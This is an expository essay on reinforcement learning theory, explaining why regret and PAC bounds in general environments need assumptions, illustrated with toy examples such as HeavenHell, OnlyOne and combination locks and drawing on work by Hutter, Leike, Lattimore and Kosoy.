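# Finite-time guarantees in general reinforcement learning: why regret and PAC bounds need assumptions about the environment

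## What it means to learn an unknown environment, and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. Most of its theory assumes that the environment has a limited number of situations, and that the agent can see which one it is in and returns to each many times. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. This line of work goes back to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that treats every computable environment as possible. Theorists can prove that certain agents eventually behave optimally across a very wide range of environments, but in general they cannot say how long this takes or how much reward the agent loses on the way. A finite-time guarantee is a bound on that time or loss that can be computed in advance. Whether such a bound exists depends on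 what we assume about the environment.

### Agent, environment, history

At each step t, an agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, possibly at random. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history and the current action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards are finite. With suitable discounting, described below, these conditions ensure that every environment has an optimal policy.

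The running example is a family of machines, each with two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of ½. On machine k, the right button gives 0 before step k and 1 from step k on. There is one such machine for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, plus a dud whose right button always gives 0. The best policy is to press left before step k and right from then on if the machine is machine k, and to always press left if it is the dud. The agent sees its rewards but isn't told which machine it has.

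These machines form an environment class, the set of environments that the agent treats as possible. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in this class. Leike regards it as a weak assumption when the class is as large as the set of all computable environments, but it is a strong one when the class is a short list of candidates.

### Why the agent cannot simply count

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation, called the state, and the current action. An agent that repeatedly takes the same action in the same state can record how often each outcome follows, and these frequencies approach the true probabilities. Algorithms for MDPs typically rely on this, so they need to visit every state several times, or even infinitely often, as Leike notes.

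A history never repeats, because each step makes it longer. The agent also cannot safely discard most of it, because in the general problem no shorter summary is guaranteed to keep everything relevant. We can describe any environment in terms of states by treating each history as a separate state, but then the agent visits each state at most once and records at most one outcome there.

Suppose the agent has pressed the right button on each of the first 500 steps and received nothing. If the machine were an MDP with a single state, this would be excellent evidence that the right button is worthless. In the class above, it rules out machines 1 to 500 but doesn't change how plausible machine 501, all later machines and the dud are relative to one another.

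What the agent can do is test whole environments against the history. If the candidates are deterministic, one wrong prediction eliminates a candidate. If they are random, an unlikely observation only counts against it. A Bayesian agent does this by giving each environment ν a prior weight w(ν) and updating it after a history h:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions taken, and ξ(h) is the weighted average of these probabilities over the class. But the history contains evidence only about actions that the agent took. An agent that always presses the left button will predict its own rewards perfectly but never find out what the right button does.

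### Value and the effective horizon

Since a sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, the agent weights the reward at step t by a discount γ(t), chosen so that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write Γ(t) for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γ(t) + γ(t+1) + … . The value of a policy π in an environment μ, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

V(π, μ, h) = E[ γ(t)·r(t) + γ(t+1)·r(t+1) + … | h ] / Γ(t)

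where E is the expectation when π acts in μ. Division by Γ(t) normalises the value to lie between 0 and 1, so that values at step 10 and at step 10,000 are comparable. Pressing left for ever has value ½ at any time.

The effective horizon H(t, ε) is the smallest number of steps n for which Γ(t+n)/Γ(t) is at most ε. Whatever happens beyond it can change the value by at most ε. With geometric discounting, where the weight at step t is a constant such as 0.9 raised to the power t, the horizon never changes. For 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps. With other discount functions, the horizon grows as the agent ages. If the weight falls as 1/t², the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 99 times the agent's age, and some functions in between give a horizon that grows like the square root of t. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for all of these because the kind of agent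 they are looking for exists for some discount functions and not for others.

### Optimal in the limit

The natural quantity to watch is the agent's shortfall. Let h be the history that the agent's own policy π has produced in the true environment μ before step t. The shortfall is

Δ(t) = (highest value of any policy in μ from h) − V(π, μ, h)

An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class. Since the history is random, there are several ways for this to happen:

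- strong asymptotic optimality: Δ(t) → 0 with probability 1
- asymptotic optimality in mean: E[Δ(t)] → 0
- weak asymptotic optimality: (Δ(1) + … + Δ(t)) / t → 0 with probability 1

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions. Strong optimality implies each of the others, while weak optimality and optimality in mean do not imply one another. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, point out that weak optimality and optimality in mean both permit infinitely many serious mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a mistake to vanish, and weak optimality requires the fraction of time spent on mistakes to vanish. Lattimore and Hutter concede that their weak version is somewhat arbitrary. One could instead require, for example, that the number of serious mistakes grow more slowly than log t,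 but they chose the least demanding notion of this form that still made sense to them.

On the two-button machine, all three versions are within reach. Let the agent press right at step t with probability 1/t and left otherwise, until the right button pays, and then press right for ever. Call this the fading agent. On the dud its shortfall at step t is at most 1/(2t), which goes to zero. On machine k, the chance that it has still not found the payoff just before some later step t is

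(1 − 1/k) · (1 − 1/(k+1)) · … · (1 − 1/(t−1)) = (k−1)/(t−1)

and this goes to zero as well. So the fading agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the whole class. Randomness helps it here. Value is an average over the agent's own future coin-flips, so a small chance of a wasted press costs only a small amount, whereas a scheduled press costs its full price each time it comes round.

### Counting the bad steps

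A PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct", replaces the limit with a number. Fix a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In Leike's definition, an agent has sample complexity C(ε, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is ε-suboptimal on at most C(ε, δ) steps. For a class of environments the requirement is

P( Δ(t) > ε on more than C(ε, δ) steps ) ≤ δ, for every μ in the class

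The fading agent has no such bound, because its delay in finding the payoff grows with k, but a cruder agent does. This steady agent presses right with a constant probability of 1% until the right button pays. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a geometric discount of 0.9, its shortfall on the dud is always 0.005, which is within the tolerance ε, so it has no bad steps there. On machine k, it presses right at least once in the 300 steps from k onwards with probability above 95%. Up to 43 steps before k can also be bad, because the coming delay already lies inside the effective horizon. So with probability above 95% the agent has at most 343 bad steps, however late the payoff begins.

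However, the steady agent never becomes optimal. On the dud, it wastes one press in a hundred forever, which the PAC criterion allows at this tolerance.

### Regret

Regret adds up what the agent has lost. Over the first m steps it is

R(m, π, μ) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ over m steps) − (expected total reward of π in μ over m steps)

This definition does not use discounting. The bounds of interest grow more slowly than m, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The steady agent fails on the dud, where it loses 0.005 on every step, so its regret is m/200.

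A third agent, the squares agent, presses right at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and switches to the right button for good once that button gives a reward. In m steps it makes at most √m wasted presses, each of which loses ½. After the right button starts giving rewards, the agent waits at most 2√m + 1 steps for the next perfect square, and loses ½ at each step. Its regret is therefore at most 1.5√m + ½ on every machine in the class. Yet it has no PAC bound for a small tolerance, because on the dud with a discount of 0.9, its shortfall is at least 0.05 at each of the infinitely many perfect squares.

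Leike and colleagues use a similar example to show that low regret does not imply that the shortfall vanishes. In their environment, one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other always gives a reward of 1. A policy that picks the worse action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows only logarithmically, but its shortfall returns to at least 1 minus the discount factor at each of those steps. A vanishing shortfall implies low regret only under conditions on the discounting and on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

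### Which life the agent is compared with

In the two-button machine, no press affects what later presses can earn. Suppose it also had a third button that cuts the power, making all later rewards 0. An agent that presses this button on step 1 has one bad step. From step 2 onwards, every policy has value 0 given the agent's history, so the agent's shortfall is zero and it is strongly asymptotically optimal. It also satisfies a PAC bound of one bad step. However, its regret on the dud is m/2, because regret compares the agent with a policy that started at step 1 and never cut the power.

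When Lattimore and Hutter proposed their definitions, they recognized that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, since once there it does as well as any agent could. They consider this an unavoidable consequence of learning where mistakes may be final, and they observe that PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs have the same defect. A trap is a situation from which the lost value can never be regained. Any criterion that evaluates the agent only from its current history onward ignores the loss from traps it has already entered, but that loss can make regret grow in proportion to m.

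Regret does not discount rewards, so a policy that is optimal under discounting can still have high regret. Suppose that a button pays 1 once and then cuts the power, and that the agent has a discount factor of 0.3. Pressing the button at once has value 0.7 and pressing left for ever has value ½, so the discounted optimum is to take the 1 and receive nothing afterwards. This choice has regret of about m/2, even though the agent is perfectly informed. Leike and colleagues note that, in general, even the optimal discounted policy may have linear regret if the environment does not allow recovery.

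### A time for each environment, or a time for all

The criteria also differ in the order of their quantifiers, and this matters most for the question of finite-time guarantees. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, optimality in mean is equivalent to the following statement:

for every environment μ in the class, and every ε and δ above 0, there is a time T such that P(Δ(t) > ε) < δ at every step t ≥ T

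A PAC bound puts the environment last:

for every ε and δ above 0, there is a number C such that, for every environment μ in the class, P(Δ(t) > ε on more than C steps) ≤ δ

In the statement about the limit, T may depend on μ, which the agent does not know. The fading agent shows how weak this guarantee can be. To have found the payoff with probability 95%, it needs until step 2,001 on machine 101 and until step 20,001 on machine 1,001. Although there is such a time for each machine, no single time is enough for all of them. An observer who sees the agent still pressing left at step 20,001 cannot tell whether it is correctly doing so on the dud or has not yet found the payoff on machine 5,000.

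The number C is the same for the whole class, so one can state it before the agent starts. It counts bad steps but does not limit when they occur, so the steady agent's 343 bad steps may all occur around step ten million.

"Sublinear regret" can describe a guarantee for each environment separately or a uniform guarantee for the whole class. In the first sense, regret divided by the number of steps m goes to zero in each environment, and the fading agent achieves this on every machine. But after 1,000 steps on machine 368 it has lost about 187 units of reward, and for any larger m there is a machine on which it loses roughly 18% of m. The squares agent has a uniform bound, which holds for every environment in the class. After 1,000 steps, it has lost less than 48 units on any machine. Leike calls a class learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee, and the meaning of this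 definition depends greatly on which kind of guarantee is intended.

For a finite class, the order of the quantifiers matters less. If each of ten environments has its own time T, the largest of the ten works for all of them. But we can know that a largest time exists without knowing how large it is, and a finite-time guarantee requires a size that follows from stated properties of the class.

### The tension in asymptotic optimality

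Lattimore and Hutter, who developed asymptotic optimality, call it "mathematically pleasant" to characterise intelligent behaviour by its limit, but say that in practice "we usually care about more immediate behaviour". They expected results about immediate behaviour to be hard to get but worth the effort.

Leike and colleagues point out that discounting gives priority to the present over the future, while asymptotic optimality concerns only the limit. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 places 99% of its initial weight on the first 44 steps, yet it could take the worst available actions for all 44, or for the first million, and still be asymptotically optimal. They would prefer finite-time guarantees, but judge that "without additional assumptions this is likely impossible in this general setting". Their reason is that the environment class can be very large and non-compact (roughly,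 finitely many representative environments may not be enough to cover it to a given accuracy).

"Likely" is appropriate because the remark comes without a proof. In his thesis of the same year, Leike considers the requirement that the time until the agent is probably near-optimal grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ, and writes without hedging that in general environments "this is impossible". Lattimore sounds more hopeful in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*. He reports finite sample-complexity bounds in very general settings, finds that learning is impossible in some extreme cases, and concludes that some form of learning is usually possible as long as the class of environments is not too large.

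But whether a class allows finite-time bounds depends only partly on its size. The two-button class is infinite, yet it allows both a PAC bound and a uniform regret bound, because a single press at the right time reveals the payoff and no press does lasting harm. If either property is missing, the arguments for those bounds fail. The next nine cases test the judgement of Leike and colleagues, starting with a class of only two environments.

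## One irreversible first choice: why regret can be linear with only two possible environments

A class of only two environments can rule out every regret bound that grows only like √m, even though the infinite two-button class allows one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the standard example, called HeavenHell.

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only its first action matters. In environment μ1, choosing 1 first leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and choosing 0 first leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In environment μ0, the outcomes are swapped. The first action also determines the first reward, so the agent's total reward over m steps is either m or 0.

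The problem is otherwise very easy. Both environments are deterministic MDPs with three states (start, heaven and hell), and the agent can see which state it is in. The class contains the true environment, which a single reward is enough to identify.

### Every policy has regret of at least m/2 somewhere

Let p be the probability that a policy chooses action 1 first. The agent has observed nothing at that point, so p is the same in both environments. The best policy for each environment earns m, which gives

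regret in μ1 = m − p·m = (1 − p)·m

regret in μ0 = m − (1 − p)·m = p·m

The regrets in the two environments add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Hutter makes the argument for an agent that does not randomise, which has regret 0 in one environment and m in the other. Making the first choice by tossing a fair coin reduces the worst-case regret to m/2, the lowest any policy can achieve.

More data cannot help, because the agent already knows everything about its environment after step 1, and a longer life only increases the loss. Shrinking the class doesn't help either, since the only smaller classes contain a single environment and leave nothing to learn. Even with good advance information, regret still grows linearly in m. If μ1 has a probability of 99% and the agent chooses accordingly, its regret averages m/100.

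Hutter uses HeavenHell to explain why bounds from sequence prediction do not carry over to agents that act. In sequence prediction, a wrong prediction loses one step's reward but does not change the sequence, and Hutter calls environments of this kind passive. In HeavenHell, one action fixes every later reward. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) therefore say in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* that undiscounted regret bounds require assuming some form of ergodicity, which roughly means that no action can permanently cut the agent off from part of the environment.

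### The same agent passes the other tests

An agent that chose wrongly and is now in hell fell short only at step 1. With values normalised to lie between 0 and 1, its shortfall there was 1 if it did not randomise and ½ if it tossed a coin. It has had no shortfall since, like the agent that cut the power on the two-button machine, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal and satisfies a PAC bound of one bad step. After a million steps in hell, its record of shortfalls differs from that of an agent in heaven by one step at most.

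The PAC criterion can even favour an agent that falls into the trap. The steady agent's bound on the two-button machines was 343 bad steps, so the agent that cuts the power and never earns anything has far better sample complexity.

Lattimore and colleagues noticed this problem when they asked whether their own learning algorithm could match the best possible sample complexity in every class. In some classes, which they call unrealistic, the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity should jump into a trap, where it receives low rewards for ever but is never suboptimal again. Their algorithm would not do so, and would therefore compare badly. They regard this as a fault of the criterion, since no realistic measure would rate such a jump as good. That seems right, but it is hard to see an easy fix. Regret does include the loss, but in HeavenHell every policy has linear regret in one of the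 two environments, so no agent can achieve low worst-case regret, however careful it is.

### Counting wrong decisions

Hutter responds by changing what counts as a mistake. He proposes to call an agent asymptotically optimal if D_n/n goes to zero, where D_n is the expected number of the first n steps on which the agent's action differs from the one a fully informed agent would choose from the same history. In hell all actions are equally good, so a difference there should not count, and Hutter suggests weighting each difference by the value it loses. The weighted version closely resembles weak asymptotic optimality.

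A wrong first choice in HeavenHell then counts as one wrong decision instead of m lost rewards. Hutter writes that "in a sense, this is fairer", because the agent had too little information to choose correctly.

But D_n penalizes an agent just as little when it could have had the information. Suppose we add a third action, looking, which gives a reward of 0 and shows which of the other two actions leads to heaven, while leaving both available. An agent that looks first and then chooses loses one unit of reward in either environment, so the class now has a regret bound of 1. An agent that chooses without looking still has regret of at least m/2 in one of the two. Yet D_n/n goes to zero for both agents, because each makes at most one wrong decision (for the first agent this is looking, which an informed agent would skip). Hutter's defence of the criterion does not cover this case, because it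 relies on the agent's ignorance being unavoidable, as it was with only two actions.

### Calling the Bayes-optimal policy optimal

Another response is to give up guarantees that hold in every environment. Hutter suggests that AIXI can be regarded as optimal by construction, and compares it with the classical treatment of bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. The traditional solution puts a uniform prior on the probabilities and maximises the expected reward, and Hutter notes that many people regard the result as optimal. AIXI uses a different prior, which gives environment ν weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. On this view, a theorem that compares AIXI with an informed agent measures how much harder the task becomes when the environment is unknown, and does not test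 whether AIXI is optimal.

In HeavenHell, if the prior puts weight w on μ1, the Bayes-optimal policy chooses action 1 when w is above ½ and action 0 when it is below. Its expected value under the prior is the larger of w and 1 − w, and no policy does better.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Hutter offers this property as a defence of AIXI that depends less on the prior, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy has it when the class contains all computable environments. If a rival policy beat a policy π in one environment and was never worse in the others, the two would have to choose different actions at some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces this history, then leads to heaven if the agent takes π's action and to hell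 otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption that it is never worse.

### A prior that locks the agent in

The defence of AIXI therefore rests on its prior, and Leike and Hutter show how badly a prior can turn out. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable environment (and to some others that a program can only approximate from below). The corresponding mixture ξ is the weighted average of all these environments. Under the same assumptions about rewards, actions, observations and discounting as before, their theorem states the following:

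for every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history h that is consistent with π and has V(π, ξ, h) > ε, the action that π takes is the only optimal action under ξ′

They call the prior behind ξ′ dogmatic. To construct it, they define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 for ever after the first deviation. They then set

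ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so its posterior weights stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. If it continues with π, its expected value is at least V(π, ξ, h), which is above ε. If it deviates, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is below ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell.

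On machine 1 of the two-button class, the right button always pays 1. Let π be the policy of always pressing left, which earns ½ per step. With a small enough ε, a Bayes-optimal agent with the dogmatic prior presses left forever. Its regret is m/2, the same as for the coin-tosser in HeavenHell, although machine 1 contains no trap. This time the agent also fails the other criteria, because the shortfall stays at ½ and every decision is wrong. The agent's learning does not correct the error. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's predictions about the value of its own policy converge to the truth, but pressing left gives no evidence about the right button.

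The theorem guarantees the lock only while the value that ξ predicts for π is above ε. At or below ε, the agent may deviate because it has little expected reward to lose. A policy that earns almost nothing is therefore harder to enforce than a mediocre one. In sequence prediction, a dogmatic prior can still hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

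The theorem shows only that bad priors exist, and Leike and Hutter describe them as the result of unlucky or adversarial choices of a universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language in which we measure the length of descriptions. But a bad language can be close to a good one. In the construction for ε = 0.01, translating a program from the original language into the dogmatic one adds at most 7 bits. The number of bits added in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the description of π, which is short for a policy like "always press left". Leike and Hutter consider such languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines using a stationary distribution over them, and found that no such distribution exists.

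### Restricting the class

The remaining response is to keep the guarantee and exclude some environments. Removing either μ0 or μ1 makes HeavenHell trivial, but before its first action the agent has no evidence about which one to remove. Theorists therefore restrict the structure of the environments. Most assume that there are no traps because, as Byrnes explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, an agent that must not miss the best option has to try everything, so it will fall into any trap that exists.

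On a suitably restricted class, a Bayes-optimal policy can also have performance guarantees. Hutter reports a 2002 theorem of his that if some single policy approaches the informed agent's average reward in every environment in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over that class does so too, at least in the limit. Bandits and ergodic MDPs are such classes. No policy meets this condition in HeavenHell, and Hutter argues that the Bayesian agent therefore can't be blamed for failing there. Restricting the class can also rule out dogmatic priors, which need to put weight on environments that punish deviation forever. As an exception to their negative results, Leike and Hutter note that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all ergodic MDPs when the effective horizon grows without bound.

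A regret bound does not require a ban on all traps, however. The panel with the looking action contains a hell and still has a regret bound of 1, because the agent can find out where hell is before it commits. Every policy fails in HeavenHell because the agent must make an irreversible choice before it has any evidence about that choice. The usual ways to rule this out are to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, or to give it an advisor who knows which actions are safe.

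### Kosoy's case for regret bounds

In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, describes two ways to define intelligence. One is diminishing regret, which is problematic when traps are possible, and the other is Bayes-optimality, which remains well defined. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) still argues for guarantees that hold in each environment separately, the most common of which are regret bounds, and gives three reasons.

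- An agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. To learn which environment is the true one is therefore to converge to optimal behaviour in it, and a theory of such guarantees tells us what an agent can learn and how fast.
- A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we only observe one. Without a guarantee for individual environments, it is unclear why such an agent should do well in ours.
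- Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, and they turned out to be able to write code and design rockets. This hints at some guarantee that covers more than the environments in which selection took place.

In a comment on Byrnes's essay she goes further, saying that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret (regret averaged over the prior) for some natural prior. In HeavenHell this regret is at least m times the smaller of the two prior weights, so the regret per step can vanish only if the prior excludes one of the environments.

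The first reason justifies only a weaker guarantee than a regret bound. After one step in HeavenHell, the agent knows which environment it is in and behaves optimally from then on, so by Kosoy's definition it has learned this fact. Its regret comes from having to act before it knew. Asymptotic optimality would satisfy the first reason equally well, except that it doesn't limit how long learning takes.

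An advocate of Bayes-optimality can answer the other two reasons by pointing to where the prior came from. Evolution selected, from many priors, those that worked in this world, so it is no coincidence that the surviving agents do well here. This does not explain why a prior selected on the savannah should also work for rocket design. The explanation may be a guarantee over a broad class of environments, or that savannahs and rockets obey the same physics.

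Regret also depends on whether the uncertainty is within one environment or about which environment the agent is in. If we replace the two environments with a single one in which a hidden fair coin toss determines which action leads to heaven, every policy earns m/2 on average, so every policy has zero regret. A Bayes-optimal agent that considers μ0 and μ1 equally likely faces the same decision problem, but its regret is at least m/2 in one of them.

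However, Bayes-optimality is hard to compute. Kosoy notes that algorithms can approach it in polynomial time for MDPs with few states and no irreversible transitions. Once traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. This holds even for a small number of deterministic environments.

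Kosoy attributes the difficulty in HeavenHell to the way theorists usually define guarantees, not to the agent, and considers it hard to fix. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the same pair of environments and calls it a big open question what an agent should do when there may be traps.

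## One rewarded action among many: why a simple environment can still take exponentially long to learn

Hutter's second example, OnlyOne, has no traps, unlike HeavenHell. It has finite-time bounds, but they can be far too large to be useful.

The agent has N actions. One of them, y\*, always gives a reward of 1, and the others always give 0. The agent's actions never change these rewards, so it can switch to y\* at any time and receive a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The class contains one environment for each possible y\*, and the agent observes only its rewards.

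### Counting the errors

An error is any action other than y\*. An agent that tries the actions one by one and then repeats the first one that gives a reward makes at most N − 1 errors, however long it runs. Each error loses one unit of reward, so the agent's regret is also at most N − 1. The number of bad steps in the PAC sense has the same limit, because the agent's shortfall is zero once it has found y\*. The class therefore has uniform regret and PAC bounds, and the regret bound doesn't grow with m.

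No deterministic policy has a better worst case. If every reward is 0, the policy produces a fixed list of actions. The first N − 1 entries contain at most N − 1 different actions, so at least one action is missing. In the environment where the missing action is y\*, the policy receives only zeros for the first N − 1 steps, and all of these steps are errors.

Randomising halves this number. Suppose that y\* is equally likely to be any of the N actions. A deterministic policy that never repeats a failed action is equally likely to find y\* on its first try, its second, and so on up to its Nth, so its expected number of errors is

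(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) / N = (N − 1)/2

A policy that repeats failed actions does no better. A randomised policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start, so its expected number of errors, averaged over all possible y\*, is also at least (N − 1)/2. Its expected number of errors must therefore be at least this large for some y\*. An agent that tries the actions in random order makes exactly (N − 1)/2 errors on average for every y\*.

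In its first m steps, for m up to N, this random-order agent earns m(m + 1)/(2N) on average. With N = 2^20 = 1,048,576, it earns less than half a unit of reward on average in its first 1,000 steps, while an agent that knows y\* earns 1,000.

### The same bound in terms of description length

These environments are simple because a program can describe any of them by naming y\* and adding a short rule shared by the whole class. Most actions take about log₂ N bits to name, because there are too few shorter programs to name them all. Hutter includes only actions whose shortest description has about this length, which still leaves a number of environments proportional to the number of actions. N and the worst-case number of errors are therefore both 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor.

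An agent can make fewer errors if y\* has a shorter description. At most 2^k actions have a shortest description of k bits or fewer, so an idealised agent that tries actions in order of description length makes fewer than 2^K(y\*) errors. The agent is idealised because no program can compute these lengths in general. Hutter concludes that about 2^K(μ) is the best error bound we can expect in terms of K(μ) alone.

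He nevertheless calls this bound "vacuous". He has in mind an agent that receives input from something like a digital video camera. He suggests roughly 2^16 bits per interaction, a lifetime of 2^32 steps and 2^65536 possible combinations of action and perception. Such an agent can try only a tiny fraction of its possible actions. Since an agent with a lifetime of m steps can make at most m errors, a bound far above m is uninformative.

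As with HeavenHell, Hutter does not blame the agent. He concludes that useful bounds for agents must depend on properties of μ besides its complexity, or apply only to restricted classes.

### Why prediction is so much easier

For sequence prediction, K(μ) alone does give a useful bound. Ray Solomonoff proved it in 1978 for binary sequences. Let μ be any computable probability distribution over such sequences, and let ξ be a universal mixture as in the previous section, but over distributions that generate sequences. In Hutter's statement of the theorem, the total expected squared error satisfies

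Σ E[ ( ξ(0 | x₁…x₍t₋₁₎) − μ(0 | x₁…x₍t₋₁₎) )² ] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + c

Here the sum runs over all steps t = 1, 2, 3, …, E is the expectation under μ, and c is a constant that does not depend on μ. Since ½ · ln 2 is about 0.35, each extra bit in the description of μ adds only about 0.35 to the bound on the total error over infinitely many steps.

The reason is easiest to see for a single computable sequence x. The mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive symbols. If the predictor always guesses the more probable symbol, a wrong guess means that the actual symbol had a probability of at most ½, so each wrong guess at least halves the product. Since the product can't fall below 2^(−K(x)), there can be at most K(x) wrong guesses. Hutter gets the bound on squared errors from the same product, using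 the inequality (1 − a)² ≤ −½ · ln a for a between 0 and 1.

For random sequences, even a predictor that knows μ makes errors, so Hutter bounds how much more the universal predictor loses. If each step's loss is between 0 and 1 and the predictor that knows μ has an expected loss of L over n steps, the universal predictor's expected loss is at most 2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)) higher. For K(μ) = 20 and a million steps, the difference is at most about 7,500.

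To compare the two problems, suppose that N = 2^20 and that the sequence repeats y\*, written as a string of 20 bits, forever. The shortest program for the sequence has about 20 bits plus a constant for the instruction to repeat, so the predictor makes at most about 20 errors plus that constant. The agent in OnlyOne makes up to 1,048,575 errors if it is deterministic, and about 524,288 on average if it tries the actions in random order.

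The predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but the agent sees only the result of the action it took. If it takes action 7 and receives 0, it rules out only action 7. With 2^20 candidates, this first failure provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information. If the agent could ask which half of the remaining candidates contains y\*, 20 questions would be enough, but OnlyOne has no action for asking this. With only two actions, the agent learns as much as the predictor, because a reward of 0 for one shows that the other is right.

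An action in OnlyOne changes only what the agent finds out, whereas in HeavenHell it changed what the agent could earn later. The effect on information alone is enough to rule out a bound like Solomonoff's. Hutter had already made this point in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* about minimising an unknown function in few trials, where the choice of trials affects which information the system gathers.

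### Combination locks

OnlyOne is hard only when it has an enormous number of actions. An environment with few actions can also be hard if the reward depends on a long sequence of them. One example is a lock with A buttons that opens only after H correct presses in a row. The agent makes H presses, receives a reward of 1 if all were correct and 0 otherwise, and then starts over. A wrong press spoils only the current attempt, so mistakes do less harm here than in most environments in general reinforcement learning, where nothing guarantees a restart.

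If the agent learns nothing before the end of an attempt, each sequence of presses corresponds to a single action in OnlyOne. There are A^H sequences, so by the same proof a deterministic agent can fail up to A^H − 1 times, and a randomised one about half as many. With two buttons and 20 presses there are again 2^20 possibilities, and trying them all takes about 21 million presses. Describing the lock still takes only about 20 bits plus a constant.

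If the agent instead sees immediately when it presses a wrong button, each failed attempt rules out one button at one position, and the agent can reuse the correct presses before the mistake. The agent therefore fails at most H(A − 1) times, which is 20 times for the lock with two buttons.

To benefit from this, however, the agent has to explore systematically. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock with visible states and two actions to show how badly random exploration can fail. One common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. In bandit problems, its regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), which is worse than the achievable √T but still useful. On the lock, H random presses are all correct with probability 2^(−H), and any algorithm that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen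 needs at least on the order of 2^H attempts.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, use the lock with hidden states to prove a precise lower bound. At each of the H steps, the environment is in either a good or a bad state, and both produce the same observation. The correct action leads from one good state to the next. Any other action leads to a bad state, and from there every action leads to another bad state until the attempt ends. The reward is zero until the end, when it is 1 with probability ½ + ε if every action was correct and with probability ½ otherwise.

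The agent now has to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one, which takes about 1/ε² tosses, and it faces A^H coins. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a lock on which, after up to A^H/(72ε²) attempts, the algorithm has at most a 2/3 chance of finding a policy less than ε below the best. For two buttons, 20 presses and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1.46 million attempts. With so many sequences, their calculation gives an even lower chance of success, at most about 17% when averaged over all possible locks.

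The bound holds even though the lock has only 2H states and deterministic transitions. It also holds when the learner has a list of A^H candidate predictors of future reward and one of them is exactly right, so realizability does not help. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) call such cases pathological because the observations carry no useful information about how the environment works.

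Learning can also be hard when every observation belongs to just one hidden state, if the learner does not know which. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses locks of this kind. In one construction, a good state can produce 2^H different observations and a bad state 2^(2H), so the learner is unlikely to see the same observation twice without an exponential number of attempts. Without further assumptions about the policies, learning remains infeasible even if the learner can start attempts from a distribution that covers the states well.

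### The general lower bound for a policy class

A lower bound of this kind applies to PAC learning in general. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that receives a class Π of policies and has to find one nearly as good as the best in Π. "Agnostic" means that Π need not contain a policy that is optimal for the environment. The PAC criterion here concerns a policy that the learner outputs at the end, instead of the number of bad steps along the way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total reward of this policy over H steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be within ε of the best in Π. Li credits the following result to Krishnamurthy and colleagues:

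for some policy class Π, every learner needs at least on the order of min{ A^H, |Π|, |X| · A } / ε² samples

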